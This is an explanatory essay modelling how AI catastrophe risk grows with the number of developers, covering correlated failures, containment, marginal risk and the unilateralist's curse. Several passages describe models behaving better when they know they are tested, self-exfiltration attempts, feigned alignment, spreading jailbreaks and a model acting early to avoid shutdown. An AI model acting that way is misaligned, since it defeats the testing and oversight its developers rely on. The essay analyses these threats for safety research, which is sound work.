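# How the risk of an AI catastrophe grows with the number of developers

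## The basic calculation and its assumptions

General AI is artificial intelligence that can do most of the cognitive work people do, including planning and acting over long periods. If one organisation builds it, others will probably follow. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, gave two reasons to expect this: the creators of a powerful system can make money by selling copies of it, and rival research groups that see what it can do will want to reproduce it. The result is a world with several developers, where a developer is any organisation or person that can build and deploy a general AI system without anyone else's consent.

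The number of developers matters because a general AI system that escaped human control might endanger everyone, including the customers of more careful firms, whereas a badly built car endangers the people near it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that the worst AI companies can endanger everyone even if the best have excellent practices.

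People disagree about how many developers there might be. Asya Bergal's *AGI in a vulnerable world* describes an extreme case in which a very large number of people can build unsafe general AI before anyone can build a safe one. Bergal observed that small teams soon reproduce the results of large organisations with far fewer resources, and that the field shares its knowledge openly. A reply to the post objected that a couple of developers will be able to build unsafe general AI before a large number can, and that one of them will probably do so. This objection rests on the first-system assumption, which is that the first general AI determines the outcome, so later developers do not matter. If this assumption holds, the overall risk is the risk from the first developer. The calculation below applies if it does not hold.

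A misaligned system pursues goals its developer did not intend. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) defines a catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A developer can cause one without wishing anybody harm, for instance by reckless deployment, which means putting a system to use without the tests and restraints that its known dangers require. The per-developer risk, p, is the probability that a given developer causes a catastrophe in a stated period. The aggregate risk, P, is the probability that at least one of N developers does so in that period.

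### From one developer to many

A developer with per-developer risk p gets through the period without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p. For two developers whose fortunes have nothing to do with each other, the probability that both get through is (1 − p) × (1 − p). For N of them it is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. Either all of them get through or at least one does not, so:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

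In words, the aggregate risk is one minus the probability that every single developer avoids a catastrophe. Some values:

| Per-developer risk (p) | 5 developers | 50 developers | 500 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 39.5% | 99.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39.4% |

When the product N × p is small, it is close to P. For 50 developers at 0.1%, the product is 5% and the true value is 4.9%. The product is slightly too high because it counts cases with two or more failures more than once. The approximation becomes less accurate as the product grows. For 50 developers at 1%, it gives 50% instead of 39.5%, and for 500 developers at 1%, it gives 500%, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 100%.

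When each developer's risk is small, having ten times as many developers raises the aggregate risk about as much as making each developer ten times as risky. To keep the aggregate risk at 1%, a lone developer could pose a risk of 1%, but each of 500 developers would have to stay at about 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000.

Because P cannot exceed 100%, each additional developer adds less to the aggregate risk than the one before. At a per-developer risk of 1%, a sixth developer adds about 0.95 percentage points, while a 501st adds less than 0.01 because a catastrophe is already almost certain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (Sotos, 2021) uses this to argue that if thousands of people can already end civilisation with biotechnology, one superintelligent machine adds little to the danger. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on how dangerous those people already are.

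### Years count as well as developers

A probability of catastrophe means little unless the period is stated. An annual risk compounds over years in the same way as over developers, because each year gives each developer another chance to fail. Over y years, the exponent becomes N × y. Fifty developers, each with a risk of 0.1% a year, produce an aggregate risk of 4.9% in one year and 39.4% in ten years, which is also the risk from 500 developers in one year.

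The formula for survival time in years comes from work on biotechnology. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, Sotos (2017) estimated how long a civilisation lasts once many of its members can destroy it. He assumed that each of those members has the same yearly probability of doing so, that they act independently, and that the first trigger ends the civilisation. The median survival time in years is then roughly 0.7 divided by the product of the number of members and the yearly probability. If 3,000 molecular biologists each have a one-in-a-million yearly probability, the median is 231 years; with 30,000 it is 23. Fifty AI developers at 0.1% a year each would give about 14 years. Sotos's probability covers every cause of disaster, including deliberate killing, ineptitude and poor design, so the formula also works for accidents alone.

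*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accounts for time with a hazard rate, the chance that the catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added together, and a total hazard H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). A hazard that sums to 0.12 over a year therefore means a risk of about 11%. The paper also separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger model whose properties are still unknown. Calendar years are a poor measure of the danger in training, because a developer takes that risk with each new frontier model and may train several in a year, for example four.

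The probability p can also change from year to year. *Safety Cases* (2024), which covers how a developer might justify deploying its systems, discusses this problem for the many AI subsystems that one developer runs. If staff catch a system making a competent attempt to copy itself out of the company's computers, they will watch all similar systems more closely and, in the extreme case, withdraw every system until they have reviewed its safety again. The risk is then roughly the probability that an attempt succeeds before staff catch any.

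The same reasoning applies to a whole industry, provided that developers hear of each other's near misses and act on them. If each developer's yearly risk started at 0.1% and halved every year, the combined risk from fifty developers over ten years would be about 9.5%, compared with 39.4% if it stayed constant.

### What the per-developer risk is made of

So far p has been a bare number. It helps to break it into a chain of events, all of which have to happen:

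p = (the developer builds general AI) × (it deploys the system) × (the system is misaligned or too loosely restrained) × (nobody contains it)

Each factor is the probability of an event given that the earlier ones have happened. In an invented example, a developer might have a 50% chance of building the system within the period and an 80% chance of deploying it, with a 5% chance that the system is misaligned or too loosely restrained and a 5% chance that nobody contains it. The product is 0.1%, the value of p in the lower row of the table. Halving any one factor also halves p, which lowers the aggregate risk for fifty developers from 4.9% to about 2.5%.

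The first factor, the chance that a developer actually builds general AI, depends on who is counted in N. If N includes everyone who could build it, this chance belongs in p. If N includes only developers who have already built it, the factor is 1, and leaving it at 50% understates p by half.

Unlike the other three factors, containment depends mostly on people and systems outside the developer's control, including governments, other companies and perhaps their AI systems. Byrnes (2022) argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios well-behaved AI systems would fail to contain out-of-control ones, because attack is easier than defence, because people would not trust the defending systems enough, or because those systems would lack the resources. If he is right, the probability that containment fails is close to 1, and safety depends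 almost entirely on the other three factors.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes an earlier calculation of this kind. It multiplies the probabilities of three premises: that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems of the relevant kind, that safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that the unsafe ones disempower humanity. The product is about 5%, but low and high values for the premises give results from about 1% to about 40%.

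That 5% is a total for the whole world, so it corresponds to P, not p. Survey estimates are also totals. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for existential risk from AI, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0 to 70%. If P is 5%, the formula gives a p of about 1% with 5 developers, 0.1% with 50 and 0.01% with 500. But the researchers were not estimating a yearly risk, and their answers vary so much that this calculation mostly shows how little anyone knows about p.

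The values of p in the table are only illustrations. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026) introduces lectures by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano considers the risk of an AI takeover high, something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast as they can. But he also says that there is no quantitative model to produce such a number and no reference class of past events to compare it with.

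### How a developer comes to deploy a dangerous system

Critch and Krueger offer a way to think about p without numbers. They focus on AI that would change the world at least as much as humanity has and that no group of people could stop, which they call prepotent. They call prepotent AI misaligned if humanity could not survive its deployment, which is a narrower test than loss of control. They then sort the routes to that outcome by asking a series of questions about the developer.

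Unrecognised prepotence occurs when a team fails to see how powerful its system is or will become. The system may gain abilities after its release, or the team may never have assessed it properly. Either way, the team designed its precautions for a weaker system. This failure is more likely if the process that selects systems happens to favour those that hide abilities people would find alarming.

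A team may know that its system is powerful and intend to do good with it, but overestimate how well the system's goals match human interests. Critch and Krueger call this unrecognised misalignment. Amodei reports reasons to doubt that testing before release would catch it. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise during some tests that it was being tested. When researchers altered a model's internal workings so that it no longer recognised the test, it behaved worse. Amodei concludes that the results of any test before release are much less certain if models can behave better because they are being tested.

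Involuntary deployment happens against the developer's wishes. Staff may release a system by accident, hackers or soldiers may take the code, or the system may escape on its own. Critch and Krueger also include a system that was safe when released but became dangerous later through interactions that nobody controlled.

The rest of p comes from voluntary deployment, in which a team knows its system is dangerous and deploys it anyway. The team may be indifferent to the consequences, or it may have accepted a confused moral argument for going ahead. Malicious deployment also belongs here, though stopping deliberate attackers is a different problem from preventing accidents. Good alignment research does little to reduce this part of p, because someone could still decline to align a powerful system even if doing so became easy.

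Before all of these questions, Critch and Krueger ask whether any single team was responsible. In their example, group A runs a system that manages the development of machine-learning software but lacks some key ability. Group B publishes an algorithm that provides it. Group A's system picks up the algorithm and becomes unstoppable, and neither group caused this alone. *TASRA* (2023), a later taxonomy of large-scale harms from AI, opens with much the same question about accountability.

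The formula has no natural place for uncoordinated development of this sort, because p describes a single developer and this danger comes from a combination of them. The danger may also grow faster than the number of developers. Going from fifty developers to five hundred raises the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 124,750, about a hundredfold. Most of these pairs will be harmless, though nobody has measured how many are not.

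### The three assumptions

Even for dangers that come from one developer at a time, the derivation makes three assumptions. One is that developers are equally likely to cause a catastrophe, so a single p can stand for all of them. Amodei's worry about the worst companies is in effect a worry that some developers are riskier than others.

The calculation also assumes that developers fail independently, so that one developer's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Multiplying the (1 − p) terms together is valid only under this assumption. Amodei gives a reason to doubt it too: AI companies broadly share their training and alignment techniques, which may fail in a correlated way.

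The last, the one-failure assumption, is that a single uncontained failure by any developer is enough to cause a catastrophe. This is why the calculation uses the probability of at least one failure rather than several. People who agree on the arithmetic disagree about this assumption. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist Ramez Naam (2026) favors having many developers because he sees concentrated power as the greatest risk and expects widely available AI to help defenders and let AI systems check one another. Asked what would change his mind, he cited evidence that one AI model by itself could pose a material extinction risk.

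## Unequal developers, shared causes and what one failure can do

### Unequal competence

Developers will differ in skill, money and caution, and the formula can allow for that. Give each developer its own risk, p₁ for one, p₂ for the next and so on. The probability that all of them avoid a catastrophe is still a product, only now of different numbers:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p_N)

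Suppose nine developers each have a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 50% risk. The probability that all ten avoid one is 0.99^9 × 0.5, or about 45.7%, so the aggregate risk is 54.3%. The average risk in this group is 5.9%. If all ten developers had that average risk, the aggregate risk would be 45.6%, so the unequal group is more dangerous by almost nine percentage points.

The difference arises because more failures coincide in the equal group, although both groups have the same expected number of failures, 0.59. If one failure is enough for a catastrophe, a second in the same period doesn't change the outcome. For example, if two developers each have a risk of 10%, there is a 1% chance that both fail and a 19% chance that at least one does. If one has a risk of 20% and the other has none, they can never both fail, and the aggregate risk is 20%. In general, if two developers'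 risks are d above and d below their average, their aggregate risk is d² higher than if both risks equalled the average.

Sotos noticed the same effect in his model of how long civilisations last. Any spread around the average probability shortens the survival time, so his bleak results are the best case for a given average. In his extreme example, one member of the civilisation is certain to trigger the disaster, and the survival time is zero however careful everyone else is.

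When all the risks are small, inequality between developers barely raises the aggregate risk. Dividing the risks in the example by ten gives nine developers a risk of 0.1% and one a risk of 5%. The aggregate risk is then 5.85%, compared with 5.75% for ten equal developers with the same average risk. But the careless developer still accounts for about five of those 5.85 percentage points. One developer with a 50% risk creates as much aggregate risk as 69 developers with a 1% risk each.

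When developers are this unequal, safety work reduces the aggregate risk most if it reaches the careless one. In the original group of ten, a new safety technique that only the nine careful developers adopted would lower the aggregate risk from 54% to 50% at best, even if it made them perfectly safe. If the careless developer halved its own risk to 25%, the aggregate would fall to 31%, and if it left the field, to under 9%.

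A larger field is also more likely to include a reckless developer. Suppose each developer has a one-in-twenty chance of being reckless, with a 50% risk of causing a catastrophe, and otherwise has a 1% risk. The chance that at least one is reckless is 23% among five developers and 64% among twenty, and the aggregate risk rises from 16% to 50%. The simple formula gives the right answer with the average risk of 3.45%, because nobody knows in advance which developers are reckless and each newcomer is an independent random draw. It would understate the danger if newcomers were more careless than existing developers.

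Sotos also let the number of dangerous actors grow. If it grows by only 1% a year, a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190.

### When failures share a cause

The assumption that developers' risks are independent is harder to defend. Amodei doubted it because AI companies use much the same training and alignment techniques. David Krueger, who wrote *ARCHES* with Critch, makes a similar point in a footnote to his post *marginal risk is bs*. He argues that if the danger comes from not knowing whether the technology itself is safe, developers are less like separate coin flips and more like coins that all land the way the first one does.

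If 20 developers each have a 10% risk of failure and fail independently, the aggregate risk is 88%. But if they all rely on one alignment method that works either for everybody or for nobody, and this is the only source of danger, the aggregate risk is 10%, the same as for a single developer.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose half of each developer's 10% risk comes from a shared cause, so there is a 5% chance that the cause strikes and every developer fails. If it doesn't strike, each developer must still have about a 5.3% chance of failing independently to bring its total risk to 10%, because 0.95 × 0.947 is about 0.90. The probability that none of the 20 developers fails is then 0.95 × 0.947^20, or about 32%, which makes the aggregate risk about 68%.

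A convenient way to express this is the effective number of developers, meaning the number of independent developers that would produce the same aggregate risk. About 11 independent developers at 10% each would give 68%, so the 20 partly dependent developers count as 11. For other degrees of sharing, the figures for 20 developers at 10% are:

| Part of each developer's risk that has a shared cause | At least one fails | Effective number of developers | Average number of failures, if there are any | Ten or more fail |
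|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 20 | 2.3 | 0.0007% |
| Half | 68% | 11 | 3.0 | 5% |
| Nine tenths | 27% | 3 | 7.4 | 9% |
| All | 10% | 1 | 20 | 10% |

As a rule of thumb, the effective number of developers is the actual number, N, multiplied by the independent fraction of the risk, plus the shared fraction. With half the risk shared, 20 developers count as 10.5 and 500 count as about 250. Even with nine tenths of the risk shared, 500 developers count as roughly 50. A moderate amount of dependence therefore does not make a crowded field safe. The number of developers stops mattering only when the shared cause accounts for nearly all of the risk.

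Uncertainty about the difficulty of alignment has a similar effect, because the difficulty is the same for every developer. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy, with p at 0, or hard, with p at 20%. Each developer's risk is still 10% on average. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one fails is 0 if alignment is easy and 99% if it is hard, so the aggregate risk is 49%.

In this example the aggregate risk never exceeds 50%, however many developers there are. It is 34% with five developers, 49% with 20 and almost exactly 50% with 200. The effective number of developers never exceeds 6.6. Sotos's remark about spread therefore needs a qualification. Differences between developers raise the aggregate risk, but uncertainty about a p they all share lowers it.

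This is not very reassuring, because the 49% reflects uncertainty about which world we live in. In the bad one, the number of developers still matters a great deal, with five giving an aggregate risk of 67% and 20 giving 99%. Anyone deciding whether to let more developers in should care mostly about that case, since the decision makes no difference in the other.

### Fewer disasters, but larger ones

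A shared cause doesn't change the expected number of failures, which is two (20 × 10%) in every row of the table, but it concentrates them in fewer possible futures. Independent failures are spread across many futures, one or two at a time, whereas with a shared cause most futures have no failures and the rest have a great many.

Whether that is an improvement depends on how many failures a catastrophe takes. Suppose the developers whose systems still work can contain the others as long as fewer than ten of the 20 fail. The risk of catastrophe is then about seven in a million if failures are independent, 5% if half the risk is shared, and 10% if all of it is. In this example, sharing the risk makes a catastrophe more likely if it takes five or more failures, and less likely if it takes fewer. Independent developers produce four or more failures with probability 13% and five or more with probability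 4%, while a fully shared cause produces either with probability 10%.

A shared cause also leaves fewer companies able to help, because a company whose own systems have just failed for the same reason cannot contain anyone else's failures.

*Safety Cases* describes this danger for the many AI systems that a single developer runs. Staff have time to tighten their controls when only one system misbehaves, but if many misbehave at once, for instance by launching simultaneous cyberattacks to copy themselves out of the company's computers, one may succeed before anybody can respond. A group might also threaten to stop running hospitals or power grids, or combine their abilities to do something that none could do alone.

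Many systems could misbehave together if they had all been pretending to share their developers' goals while waiting for an opportunity. A harmful idea might also spread among them much as ideologies spread among people, or they might infect one another. *Safety Cases* cites an experiment by Gu and colleagues in which a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to ignore its restrictions, also made the model try to pass it on to other models. Such a jailbreak could spread exponentially, and it could spread between companies if their systems talk to each other.

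The suggested defences are to monitor communication between systems, quarantine systems that start behaving badly, and ensure that the systems don't all share the same weaknesses. This variety helps if working systems can contain broken ones. But if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, variety among developers creates more separate chances for one to happen.

### Does the first system settle everything?

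How the risk grows with the number of developers therefore depends heavily on the one-failure assumption. The main alternative is the first-system assumption, under which later developers don't matter. This made most sense in a scenario that Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, describes as common in discussions a decade or two ago. In that scenario, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people, so quickly that nobody else has time to build one.

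The two assumptions give very different totals. The earlier example had nine developers at 1% and one at 50%. If all ten are certain to build general AI and each is equally likely to be first, the risk is 5.9% (the average) when only the first system counts, and 54% when any failure is enough. The careless developer supplies most of the risk in both cases, but only five percentage points in the first, because it has just a one-in-ten chance of building the system that counts.

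The number of developers also matters less if the outcome depends only on the first developer. If three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 1% when only the first one counts and 3% when any failure is enough. With a hundred such developers, the total risk is still 1% when only the first one counts, but it rises to 63% when any failure is enough.

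The first-system assumption holds only if a well-behaved first system stops dangerous later ones from appearing, and it isn't obvious that anyone would use it that way. In the post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Seth Herd supposes that developers succeed in building AI that follows orders. He argues that if progress is fairly slow, the first such system couldn't simply disable every rival. Its owners would have to sabotage other projects by hacking them and then monitor the world to prevent new ones. The attempt might fail or provoke a nuclear war, and the people in charge might lack the nerve to try it.

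After a discussion with readers, Herd changed his mind about part of this. He now thought the spread of the technology was so obviously dangerous that the first group or groups to control general AI would probably try to stop it, despite the risks. That would bring the world closer to the first-system assumption, but through a very dangerous confrontation.

Bergal's extreme case suggests the opposite. She thought it particularly likely if safe general AI is much harder to build than unsafe general AI. The first system would then be unsafe, but it might be too weak to determine the outcome, and many more systems would follow.

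### Can other systems contain a failure?

If many AI systems exist and no single one determines the outcome, safety depends on whether the well-behaved ones can contain the others. Byrnes argued in 2022 that in many scenarios they could not. According to Herd, Byrnes was thinking mainly of near-term attacks, before societies had strengthened their networks, and above all of a misaligned system starting a full nuclear exchange.

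Herd reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. An attacker can hide, build self-replicating factories, improve its own intelligence and keep developing new weapons until one is good enough. Whoever strikes first probably wins, since it is easier to set off an explosion by surprise than to stop one. Herd is describing people who deliberately order their AI systems to attack, but a misaligned system would gain just as much from surprise. He thinks the world could survive for a while with a handful of very powerful systems under a few governments. He compares this to nuclear weapons, which humanity has survived so far with only nine countries holding them.

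The strength of this argument depends on what kind of attack becomes possible. Herd quotes a more systematic version by Eli Tyre, in which the danger requires a method of conflict that favours either the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that somebody can develop and deploy cheaply or quietly. Tyre finds these conditions plausible because, out of all the possible ways to fight, the ones that get used will tend to have these properties. A defender who is well protected against most methods can still lose to one of the others.

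That is also why a general verdict on whether attack beats defence may be of little use. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, the first in a series of essays on AI and biotechnology, says the most important misconception in the debate is that such a balance exists.

The usual reply to the pessimists is that, if progress is gradual, many slightly weaker systems will already be at work when the strongest one goes wrong. For example, there might be one system that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker ones at $100 million each and a million even weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each tier costs $10 billion in total, and the two lower tiers together could well be more powerful than the top system.

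Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives a version of this reply in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, is inconsistent about speed. If the world's strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories and solar farms by 2030, he says, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He also imagines air filters inside the body, and an automatic process that goes from the discovery of a new pathogen to instructions for adjusting people's immune systems against it.

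This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that attackers will have future technology and defenders only today's. It leaves open whether people will let defenders work that fast. Sotos, writing about engineered diseases, listed the steps required before a defence helps: detecting the attack, identifying the agent, developing and testing a remedy, and manufacturing, distributing and administering perhaps billions of doses, all before the disease takes hold. Those in charge must also decide correctly and in time to use the remedy. A defence against one kind of attack may be useless against the next.

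The cost example has its own weakness, because software can be very cheap to copy. If most of the expense lies in building the strongest system and running another copy costs little, there will soon be many copies of it, and the weaker systems will matter less. Copies of one system might also act together, but this isn't certain. Two copies can pursue opposing goals, and customers have little reason to buy systems that put one another's interests ahead of the customer's.

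Buterin's reply also depends on the second-strongest system being trustworthy. If its developer used the same alignment method that failed in the strongest system, the second-strongest may be misaligned too. The case for containment is therefore strongest when failures are independent.

The aggregate risk also depends on how reliably defenders contain failures. In the earlier example of 20 independent developers at 10% each, if defenders contain nine failures out of ten, each developer's risk of causing a catastrophe falls to 1%, but the aggregate risk is still 18%. Defenders would have to contain 99 failures out of 100 to reduce it to 2%. Sotos instead accounts for defence by counting only the actors whose attacks the defences could not stop. Defence then reduces the number of dangerous actors rather than the risk from each, and it helps most if it removes the careless ones.

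### Why each developer can call its own risk small

Companies and regulators sometimes judge an AI system by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk from similar systems that other developers are already building. In *marginal risk is bs*, Krueger attacks this practice. He observes that there are only three to ten frontier developers, depending on how one counts, so naively one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. He thinks dividing an unacceptable risk of human extinction by ten would not make it acceptable.

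A commenter on the post replied with a counterexample. Suppose there are three developers, and each independently has an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone. Each is equally likely to build one first, and each has a 10% chance of aligning its system well enough. The first such system kills everyone if it is misaligned and prevents later misaligned systems if it is aligned. The total risk is the probability that anyone builds such a system, multiplied by the 90% chance that the first one is misaligned.

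| Number of developers | Someone builds the system | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

With three developers, the total risk is 89%. If any one of them stops, it is still 86%, so each developer can truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points. But these three contributions add up to less than nine of the 89 points, and the other 80 or so are not attributed to any developer. If two developers stop together, the risk falls to 72%, and if all three stop, it falls to zero. The commenter did not offer the example as a defence of the developers, and accepted that such a calculation ignores the possibility of coordination.

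Krueger agreed that his estimate had been too simple and added a footnote. When two AI systems go rogue and either would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. He also pointed out that his simple division is more accurate when the risk is small. This is correct if any one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. Three developers at 1% each produce a total risk of 2.97%, and removing one lowers it by 0.98 percentage points, very nearly a third.

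A developer's marginal risk is therefore tiny compared with the total only if the developer is much more careful than the rest, catastrophe is already close to certain, the developers' failures have a shared cause, or only the first system counts. None of these makes the overall situation safer, and a developer that appeals to its marginal risk ought to say which of them it believes.

Krueger's moral objection does not depend on the numbers. He imagines a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses with security so poor that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Learning that a second laboratory is just as careless would not make the staff's own conduct more acceptable.

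He also objects that the standard can drift. A developer that finds a step too risky can divide it into smaller ones and take them at the same overall pace, so that each looks acceptable compared with what already exists. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%.

In a separate comment on the post, a reader denied that anyone uses marginal risk in this sense to justify building general AI, and wrote that people build it because they think their own contribution improves the odds of a good future. That argument can be right, but it depends heavily on the first-system assumption. Suppose two developers have a risk of 10% each, and a more careful one with a risk of 1% joins them. If the first system determines the outcome and each of the three is equally likely to build it, the newcomer lowers the total risk from 10% to 7%. If any one failure is enough to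 cause a catastrophe, the newcomer raises it from 19% to 19.8%. To improve the odds in that case, a careful newcomer also has to do something else, such as contain other developers' failures or get them to take more care.

### Learning from failed attempts

All these calculations treat a developer's risk as fixed throughout the period. *Safety Cases* rejects the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n for a company's many AI subsystems, partly because staff react to failed attempts. The risk then depends on the probability that at least one system competently attempts something catastrophic and the probability that an attempt succeeds before staff catch one.

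If attempts are independent, the second part is easy to calculate. Let s be the probability that an attempt succeeds and c the probability that staff catch it. Any other attempt fails unnoticed, so the sequence continues until an attempt succeeds or is caught. The probability that success comes first is s / (s + c). If 5% of attempts succeed and staff catch 45%, that probability is 10%.

That result doesn't depend on the number of attempts. By the simple formula, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds if each has a 5% chance. But if staff withdraw every system as soon as they catch one attempt, the risk can't exceed 10%, however many systems the company runs.

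This is somewhat too optimistic, because an AI system can also learn. A failed attempt that nobody notices may show it how the controls work. *Safety Cases* therefore suggests giving systems many practice attempts during testing before measuring how often they succeed.

The result carries over fully to separate developers only if they all stop when any one of them catches an attempt. Suppose there are 20 developers, and each would withdraw its own systems after catching an attempt but ignore attempts caught elsewhere. In the worst case, where attempts continue until one succeeds or staff catch one, each developer has a 10% risk and the aggregate risk is 88%. If all 20 withdrew their systems as soon as any of them caught an attempt, the aggregate risk would be 10%. If ten cooperated in this way while the other ten each responded only to attempts they caught themselves, it would be 69%, because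 the ten that cooperate would count as one developer.

For that to happen, the developer that catches an attempt has to tell the others, though it may fear for its reputation, its legal position or its trade secrets. The others have to believe the report and stop, even if this costs them money. The lesson also has to apply to their systems. Shared techniques help here, because the more alike two systems are, the more a near miss with one reveals about the other. Finally, developers need time to learn from one another, which they won't have if the shared weakness appears everywhere in the same week.

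There must also be failed attempts to learn from. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons why a misaligned system might act before it is sure to win. If it expects people to shut it down or delete it, a small chance of success may be better than none. It may want something short of taking over the world, or it may misjudge its chances. The post quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who points out that a model that knows its developer will replace it within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance of success.

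If that is right, the world will probably get some warnings. If misaligned systems instead wait for a better moment to act, the absence of incidents will be misleading. In the earlier case, alignment is equally likely to be easy, with p at 0, or hard, with p at 20%. If ten of the 20 developers get through the period without a failure, the probability that alignment is easy rises from 50% to 90%, and the aggregate risk from the remaining ten is about 9%. This holds only if a misaligned system would have shown itself by then, since ten systems that were all waiting would leave the same record.

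Sotos left near misses out of his model, conceding only that people who watched the civilisation on a neighbouring planet destroy itself might behave differently afterwards. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1* explains that people usually make a technology safer by releasing early versions and correcting what goes wrong, but that nobody should release misaligned superintelligent systems to find out which alignment methods work. Developers have to learn from systems that are similar enough to superintelligent ones to be informative but too weak to do irreversible harm.

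The most careless developers are also the last to learn from incidents, since they are the least likely to report one or to stop because of someone else's. Suppose the nine careful developers from the first example shared every near miss, and this cut their combined risk from nearly 9% to 1%, the risk that one of them poses now. With the tenth developer still at 50%, the aggregate risk would fall only from 54% to 50.5%.

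## Well-meaning developers who decide alone

Developers who are all careful and want what is best for humanity can still deploy a dangerous system, because they will disagree about whether a particular system is safe enough. If any of them can deploy it without the others' consent, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and that developer has usually underestimated the risk.

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) named this problem in a working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse*. They later published a revised version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when each of several well-meaning actors can do it alone, based on a noisy estimate of its value. In one of their examples, twenty nations can each afford to cool the planet by spraying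 sulphates into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the planet still cools because one goes ahead.

The idea of the unilateralist's curse comes from what economists call the winner's curse in auctions. When bidders estimate the value of an oil field and the highest bid wins, the winner has probably overestimated it. Unlike the bidders, who want a bargain, the actors in the unilateralist's curse want only the common good.

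### The model

Suppose N actors are considering the same act, such as deploying a certain kind of AI system. The act's true value to everyone combined, V*, is positive if it does more good than harm. Nobody knows V*. Each actor's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the errors are independent and average zero. Each actor goes ahead if its own estimate is positive.

Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. If V* is negative, an actor correctly holds back when its error is too small to lift the estimate above zero, which has probability F(−V*). All N actors hold back with probability F(−V*)^N, so the probability that at least one of them does the harmful act is:

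P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

This is the basic formula for aggregate risk, with p equal to 1 − F(−V*). Honest misjudgement now explains p, as in Critch and Krueger's unrecognised misalignment.

If V* = −1 and errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1, then F(1) is 0.841, so a single actor has a 16% chance of going ahead by mistake.

| Number of actors | At least one does the harmful act |
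|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 49.9% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

The probability is just under 50% with four actors and passes 50% with a fifth, although Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% with four.

Errors of judgement are much less likely to prevent a beneficial act than to cause a harmful one. If V* is +1, nothing happens only if all five actors underestimate it badly, which has a probability of about one in 10,000. The group therefore leans towards action even though no individual does.

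As a group grows, its average estimate becomes more accurate, which is why juries and votes can work well, but its highest estimate becomes less accurate. With these errors, the most optimistic of five actors overestimates the value by 1.16 on average, and the most optimistic of twenty by 1.87. As N grows, P approaches 100%, unless errors have an upper limit and the act is so bad that even the largest error couldn't make it look good.

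### What this means for a decision to deploy

The unit of V* is the size of a typical error in developers' estimates, so V* = −1 only describes how hard a harm is to see, however severe it is. An AI system that would kill everyone could still be at −1 if developers' estimates of its value were spread widely enough. At −3, almost anybody can see that the act is bad. Each actor goes ahead with probability 0.13%, and it takes about 500 actors for the chance that at least one goes ahead to reach 49%.

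Better testing can therefore greatly reduce this risk. If developers halved the typical error in their estimates, the value of the same harmful system would be two typical errors below zero instead of one. The chance that at least one of five developers deploys it would fall from 58% to 11%.

One developer's restraint helps much less. In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release to the public. According to *The Deferral Trap*, the company had concluded that the cybersecurity abilities of the model, Claude Mythos Preview, made broad release irresponsible. It gave selected partners access so that defenders could prepare before less responsible actors had an equivalent model. But Anthropic could decide only for itself, whether or not it judged correctly. Suppose five developers reach the same capability,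 the true value of general release is −1, and one of them declines to release. If the other four learn nothing from the refusal, the chance that at least one of them releases its system is still 49.9%.

Developers also face this decision repeatedly. If five of them reconsidered every quarter and made fresh errors each time, they would make twenty estimates in a year, with a 97% chance of at least one mistake. Fresh errors are unlikely because the same staff will tend to repeat their earlier reasoning, but people and evidence change, and a refusal is rarely final. A deployment, however, can be permanent if the developer publishes the model for anyone to copy. Bostrom and colleagues note that the curse is milder for acts that people can undo, though undoing them takes effort and the harm may come before anyone notices it.

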